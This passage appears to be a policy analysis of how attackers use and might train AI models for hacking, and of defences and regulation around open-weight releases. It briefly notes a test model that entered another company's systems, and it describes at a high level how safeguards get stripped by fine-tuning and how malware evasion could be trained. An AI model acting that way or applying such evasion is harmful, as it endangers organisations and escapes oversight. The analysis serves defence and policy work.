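| Model the attacker trains | High | Expert time, a test system and hardware | Nothing, if the attacker runs it privately | The attacker may have to train again |

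Low running costs are one of the main arguments for training a small model, but they matter little to attackers who use stolen access, because someone else pays the bill. Anthropic reports that a single French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys (the codes that let software use a paid AI service) and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. In October, Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers had built an AI agent to take over other people's exposed models.

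Buyers of illicit access to AI models can be victims too. One group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

Another criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to access an unreleased Claude model. It never got access. This is only one case, but the group evidently thought a better general-purpose model was worth considerable effort and risk.

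Attackers have good reason to stop using commercial services, because providers can monitor them. When the Russian group used Claude, for example, Anthropic was able to study its operations, ban it and publish details of its malware. But attackers can also avoid this monitoring by running an open-weight model as released, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needed no modification in the British tests that Martin reported. Training makes more sense for an attacker who needs privacy but lacks the hardware to run a large model, because renting access to one from another company would expose the requests again.

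Attackers also have less upkeep with general-purpose models. An attacker who trains a specialised model may have to pay for more training when a security product changes, while developers improve general-purpose models at their own expense. When Check Point studied the forums, even experienced sellers of offensive tools called hosting their own model "more of a burden than something productive". That may no longer be true of models released since, but training a model adds to the burden of hosting it.

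### Who would gain from training

Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Using reinforcement learning to train a model that is useful for hacking draws on all six. Few criminals are skilled in both security and model training, and those who are may earn more from attacks they can carry out immediately.

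*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the opposing case, arguing that some attackers may be AI experts who know how developers train leading models, and that computing keeps getting cheaper. The cheap training runs at Outflank and TU Wien support the cost argument, so a determined group could probably train a narrow specialist model. Whether it would do so depends on how much the model would add to what the group can already download or steal.

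Criminals who repeat one task very often probably have the most to gain from training their own models. A malware seller who has to keep programs undetected for hundreds of customers could spread the cost of training over thousands of successes, while a gang that needs a few working programs would have only those few to spread it over. Training would make sense for the seller only if they expected that general-purpose models wouldn't soon do the task as well.

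Governments have stronger reasons to train their own models. They can plan over years, they may not want a foreign company to see their targets, and some already have places to practise. The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* describes a platform called Expedition Cloud, on which teams attack replicas of real foreign networks. It records every action so that analysts can compare attempts. A specialist who reviewed the leak believes the end goal is to automate attacks. Reinforcement learning needs repeatable exercises with measured results like these, but the reported documents contain no evidence that anyone used the exercises to train a model.

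American evidence is similarly inconclusive. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brigadier General Reid Novotny, US Cyber Command's chief AI officer, said the command was building systems that could switch between models, including a Chinese open-source model or "something very boutique". He also began a remark about legal limits with "If we train a model to go hack an entire country", but this was hypothetical and doesn't show that the command has trained such a model.

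One of the command's contractors is Twenty, a start-up that helps military hackers automate their work. It won contracts worth up to $12.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). Twenty has disclosed nothing about the AI behind its software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reasoned that the $138 million Twenty had raised was too little to develop a leading general-purpose model. That sum would be more than enough to fine-tune an open-weight model, so the funding doesn't show whether Twenty trains its own.

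### Why training would be hard to see

Most of the evidence comes from sources where a privately trained model would not show up. Anthropic and Google can study misuse of their own services. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed prompt logs that Cisco's security researchers had collected from attackers' computers, but the logs came from tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, which rely on cloud-based models. Forums provide more evidence about unskilled criminals than about skilled ones, who leave far fewer traces there, according to Check Point.

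An attack may not reveal how the model behind it was trained. Check Point found that one developer had used a commercial AI tool to write 88,000 lines of malware in under a week. The code looked like the work of a team, and analysts learned how it was written only because the developer had made an unrelated security mistake.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded with high confidence that criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It based this on the style of the code, which included an invented severity score. It did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, but it did not identify the model. Such clues can suggest that a model wrote the code, but they can't show whether anyone had trained that model for the purpose.

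An attack's autonomy isn't proof that the model behind it was specially trained, either. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, described a system that exploited already patched flaws without human input. But unmodified models can now carry out whole attacks on simulated networks, so an autonomous attack gives investigators no particular reason to suspect a specially trained model.

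Better evidence would be a seized computer or a leak containing weights that match no public model, along with records of the training. Finds of this general kind do happen. Dream recovered about 1,400 files from the attackers' workspace in the Taiwan case, and the Expedition Cloud documents became public after malware infected a developer's computer. But a small number of finds could miss a rare practice. If one in 20 capable groups trained its own model, investigators who searched the complete files of ten capable groups would find no case about 60% of the time.

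## What can developers, defenders and governments do?

Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so the useful measures either come before release or make attacks less likely to succeed. Developers can delay a release or leave some material out of the training data, but they can't rely on a published model keeping its safeguards. Defenders can find and fix flaws in the months before open-weight models catch up. Governments have mostly relied on transparency rules and voluntary testing, and the main American testing scheme leaves out open-weight models.

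### Holding the weights back

In a staged release, the developer gives some people access to a model before publishing its weights, for example by offering it as an online service or sharing it with chosen testers. Casper and colleagues see this as a chance to notice unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan while that is still possible.

Chinese developers already do something like this. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro for about a month before publishing its weights, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Two weeks may be long enough to improve a model's refusals, but organisations everywhere would need far longer to repair the flaws that such a model could find.

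A trial period is useful only if bad results can stop the release. Many large developers have safety policies under which they limit a model to verified users, or don't release it publicly at all, if it crosses a set threshold for dangerous capability. Zhang cites Anthropic's Mythos as a model the company withheld because of its hacking ability.

These policies differ from company to company. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares practice in the European Union, the United States, Britain and China, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes tiers based on capability, with a decision at each tier on whether release is safe under current conditions or needs more safeguards. Current conditions matter for hacking because a model becomes less dangerous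 once defenders have fixed most of the flaws it can exploit. A developer could therefore reasonably withhold a model at first and release it months later.

The decision still depends on tests that may miss dangers. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A company that publishes weights cannot correct a wrong judgement later, as it could if it only sold access.

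Competition also limits what withholding can achieve. If one developer holds back a model and another publishes an equally capable one a month later, defenders gain a month and the first developer may lose customers. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States recognise withholding as one of the strongest safeguards, but neither country has a clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

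### Leaving attack knowledge out

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it. Models acquire most of their knowledge in the first and largest stage of training, and Casper and colleagues report that removing knowledge afterwards is difficult. In one project they describe, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

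Filtering training data has had mixed results so far. Several projects greatly reduced what models knew about biological dangers, but a filter that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science seems to produce lasting protection, whereas removing a narrow topic does not.

Removing hacking knowledge from a model's training data would also remove knowledge the model needs for programming. A bug report, for example, describes what went wrong, which inputs trigger the bug and how to fix it. Programmers need this information to avoid the same mistake, but attackers can use it to exploit unpatched machines. A model trained without any such material would write less secure code and be worse at reviewing other people's code, so few customers would want it.

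A narrower filter has to separate harmful documents from a far larger number of similar harmless ones. Suppose one document in 1,000 teaches attack skills, and a filter catches 95% of these while wrongly removing 2% of the rest. From 100,000 documents, it would remove 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. The harmless documents removed would probably be mostly about security and low-level programming, because those look most like the harmful ones.

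Even perfect filtering of the training data might achieve little. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that general skill matters at least as much as security knowledge. A user can also restore the missing knowledge by training the model on the excluded text or by giving it reference material to read as it works.

### Resisting later tampering

Some developers and researchers try to train models so that harmful fine-tuning fails or takes too many resources. According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to increase the resources needed. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues found that published defences against malicious fine-tuning generally weaken under continued training.

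Removing safeguards is still cheap, even for very capable models. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimates that stripping them from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. That might deter a hobbyist, but not a group planning to extort companies.

Most of this research is about keeping a model's refusals in place, which is a different problem from preventing someone from making it more skilled. A model that resisted all training in finding flaws would also be useless to companies such as Cisco, which trained its Antares models for defence.

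### Detection in layers

Because developers can't guarantee that a published model will stay safe, the people whose systems it might attack have to do much of the work. They shouldn't rely on a single endpoint security product to catch a malicious file. An intruder who gets a program past that product still has to explore the network, obtain passwords, reach other machines and take data out. Each of these actions can raise an alert in a different system, such as login records or network traffic monitoring.

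The chances of evading each defence multiply. Suppose 8% of malicious programs escape the endpoint product, and the intruder must then take ten further actions, each with a 10% chance of setting off an alert elsewhere. The chance of completing all ten unnoticed is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so about 2.8% of the programs lead to an undetected attack. If each action had a 20% chance of setting off an alert, that figure would fall below 1%.

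This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but real layers often fail together. An intruder using a real employee's password, for example, may look normal to several systems at once. A layer adds the most protection when it monitors something the others don't. Language models make it easy to rewrite a program so that it looks new, but an intruder stealing files still has to move them somewhere, so monitoring file transfers may still reveal the theft.

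Someone also has to act on the alerts. The attack on Taiwan's government lasted about four days, so a team that had investigated an early alert within hours might have prevented much of the loss. But more layers mean more false alarms, and a small organisation may not have enough staff to investigate them.

### Watching for bulk testing

Attackers can use security products to check whether their malware is detected, and vendors can look for customers who seem to be doing this. Training a model on a product's verdicts requires far more of them than ordinary testing does. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run on its base model used about 5.3 million attempts, and a run a hundredth of that size would still need 53,000 verdicts. An office with 20 computers would not normally produce thousands of new programs that no other customer has seen, many of them variations on one another.

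A vendor that notices this pattern can close the account, but it may learn more by quietly collecting the samples first, since they are examples of the malware it most needs to recognise. Vendors could also verify who buys their products or asks for a trial. They could share warnings with one another too, because attackers often test against several products (the one Sophos found was testing against three).

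Such monitoring is much less likely to catch somebody who revises a single program a few dozen times. It also depends on the test machines sending information to the vendor. Many products do this through a cloud service, but a vendor can't count on it. Vendors would also need a way to approve legitimate bulk testing by independent laboratories and red teams. Ordinary customers may object to closer inspection of their files.

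Vendors can also limit what each verdict reveals. An attacker who learns which feature of a program triggered the detection knows what to change, and otherwise has to guess. Vendors can't hide the block itself, because the attacker can see that the program stopped running, and delaying the block would leave customers unprotected. But they can delay or withhold the explanation. Security staff need the details to investigate real intrusions, so a reasonable compromise is to give those details to verified customers through a separate channel.

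### Patching before open models catch up

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind closed ones. A closed model therefore shows what an open one will probably be able to do a few months later, and defenders with access to it can use that time to find and repair flaws. According to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, security researchers say that companies using closed models this way may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones.

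The value of the time depends on how fast organisations install fixes. Suppose that each month after a fix becomes available, organisations install it on half of the machines that still lack it. The table gives the share of machines still exposed when an equally capable open-weight model appears.

| Fix available after | Still exposed with a 4-month lag | Still exposed with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
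| 1 month | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 2 months | 25% | 3.1% |
| 3 months | 50% | 6.3% |

The installation rate is invented for the example, but the pattern is general. With a short lag, a month's delay in preparing a fix leaves many more machines open to attack. Publishing the fix can also endanger those who haven't installed it, because attackers may find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Some industrial and medical equipment is hard to update, and its owners would do better to disconnect it from the rest of the network.

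Anyone who has to wait for access has less time. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a small number of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar group called Daybreak, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A hospital outside these groups benefits mainly from patches that others produce. The lag also doesn't protect against attackers who use closed models through stolen accounts, although the companies running those models can at least detect and ban them.

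The US government now coordinates some of this work. An executive order signed in June 2026 required the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a clearinghouse, which opened in July. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the clearinghouse's task is to coordinate vulnerability scanning, the discovery of new vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. This could especially help widely used open-source projects, where dozens of companies might otherwise find the same flaw and report it to the same few volunteers.

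### Using specialist models to find flaws first

A small specialist model such as Antares can help because it is cheap enough to run again whenever programmers change the code. But Antares missed most of the flawed files in Cisco's test, so a program isn't necessarily safe when Antares finds no flaws. A company could use Antares for constant checks and pay for a stronger general-purpose model to examine its most important code.

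False alarms become a serious problem when defenders scan large amounts of code. SuperIntel's defensive model caught about 85% of vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless ones. At these rates, if 1% of 100,000 samples were vulnerable, a scanner would raise about 850 correct alerts and 9,600 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 would be real. Systems such as Microsoft's MDASH reduce the number of false alarms people have to review by having other agents check each suspected flaw first.

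Defenders have one clear advantage in this search: they have their own source code and design documents, and permission to test as often as they like. An outside attacker often has none of these. The advantage shrinks with widely used open-source software, since everyone can read the code. The side that searches first then has the better chance of finding the flaw first.

### European and Californian rules

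The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add other models because of their capabilities. Providers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

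A threshold based on computing power can miss models that matter for hacking. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. Even at the chips' full rated speed for ordinary 16-bit calculations, that is about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

The Act also does little about cheap fine-tuning. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, a third would be 700,000 chip hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Avery spent about $1,500. The threshold spares small companies heavy paperwork, and criminals would ignore the rules anyway. The Act can therefore reduce misuse mainly by influencing what the original developer does before release.

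California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage severe risks. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about hacking and weapons risks, and have seldom required specific technical safeguards. Disclosure can expose a careless developer but doesn't stop it from publishing the weights.

### American federal measures

The June executive order also created a voluntary arrangement under which developers of the most capable models give the government early access. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that the government gets up to 30 days to assess a model before its release. Officials were to develop a classified set of hacking tests to determine which models the arrangement covers. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes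 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The order also requires federal agencies to make it easier for state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI security tools. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Attorney General must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws. Prosecution may deter people within reach of American courts, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

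The White House's testing arrangement excludes open-weight models, according to three people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the same plan, added that the government might review these models later if their abilities jumped. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check the details.

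The exemption made more sense when open-weight models were clearly weaker. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, so the scheme could cover Mythos 5 and exempt Kimi, which nobody can withdraw. Including open-weight models wouldn't compel Moonshot to take part, since the scheme is voluntary and Moonshot is in Beijing. But it would give American developers of open-weight models a reason to test them before release.

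Meanwhile, the government has taken more control over access to closed models. CNBC reported in July that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest ones, and that it had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not give approval for private companies' releases, but companies that depend on the government's goodwill may feel they have to comply with its requests.

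### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compare the models' spread with that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They argue that the models will be harder to remove because anyone can copy, alter and rename them.

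On hacking, the chairmen cite an unnamed American developer's finding from September that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity, but the lag in their own example is about five months, only slightly shorter than six.

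They also point to South Korea, where attackers breached several large banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cite, the attackers used a Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If so, the case is further evidence that attackers can do serious harm with open-weight models.

The report makes 12 recommendations, including an American initiative to build open-weight models, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and systematic testing of Chinese models, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A bill with a similar aim advanced in Congress in September. It would promote American open-source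 models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Most of these proposals address American dependence on Chinese technology rather than misuse. A rule against using a Chinese model inside a power company doesn't stop a criminal from attacking the company with it. A strong American open-weight model would give attackers another option, though its developer might be more willing to test it before release. The recommendations to share threat information and strengthen defences are more relevant to hacking.

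The chairmen's proposal to punish the copying of American models might also help if it lengthened the lag. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six Chinese companies of training their models on billions of tokens taken from American ones. The agencies call this the core of the companies' development strategy. If the agencies are right, blocking the copying would slow the release of capable open weights and give defenders more time. But the companies also do capable research themselves, so the lag might grow only slightly.

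### Could a government ban a dangerous model?

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that open and closed models should be treated alike. He opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants to ban those that fail a safety assessment. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, whose closed predecessor had entered another company's systems during a test. MacCarthy sees no reason to test the new model less strictly just because its weights would be public.

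One objection is that users can strip an open model's safeguards. He replies that they can sometimes do this to closed models too. The comparison is weak because a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model can inspect their training data and cut off their access. But his conclusion doesn't depend on it, since a test can measure what a model can do after someone removes its safeguards.

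Enforcing a ban is the harder problem. MacCarthy argues that most people get open weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who takes the opposing view that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users.

Both are partly right, because the effect of a ban depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3 needs a lot of expensive hardware, so a ban on hosting it would hinder many criminals. The small model trained at TU Wien runs on one consumer graphics card, and people could pass it around on a memory stick. A ban is therefore more practical for very large models than for small, specialised ones. It would do little to stop a foreign government with its own data centres.

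Export controls have similar limits. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy thinks the lasting answer is to cooperate with China on narrow technical dangers, and cites existing cooperation against online scam centres. Chinese companies and banks are at risk from the same models, so their government has some reason to cooperate.

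### The case for open release

Open weights let people use a model without sending their data to anyone else. In 2024, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, listed this among the main benefits of open weights, along with wider participation in research and a less concentrated AI market. Privacy is especially important in security work, because attackers would want to steal a list of a company's unrepaired flaws.

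Researchers also need to be able to inspect and modify models. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. Much of the public evidence about training models for hacking comes from universities that fine-tuned open-weight models. If only the largest companies could run these experiments, governments would have to rely on those companies' own accounts of the danger.

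An open model may be the only capable one some defenders can get. When the US government had foreign nationals barred from using Mythos, the ban also shut out security teams in friendly countries. Once those teams have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, no company or government can take it away. Closed models also refuse some legitimate security work.

Supporters of openness also argue that more flaws in software get fixed when more people examine it. Zhang doubts whether this still favours defenders. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to guard every route and can't safely hand important systems to an unreliable AI tool. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

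Whether open models help defenders more than attackers probably depends on the organisation. A large bank can use an open model to search its own code and has engineers to fix the flaws it finds. A rural water utility may have no security staff, so it gains almost nothing from the same model, while its attackers gain a good deal. The utility benefits more from suppliers that deliver fixes quickly and from help installing them.
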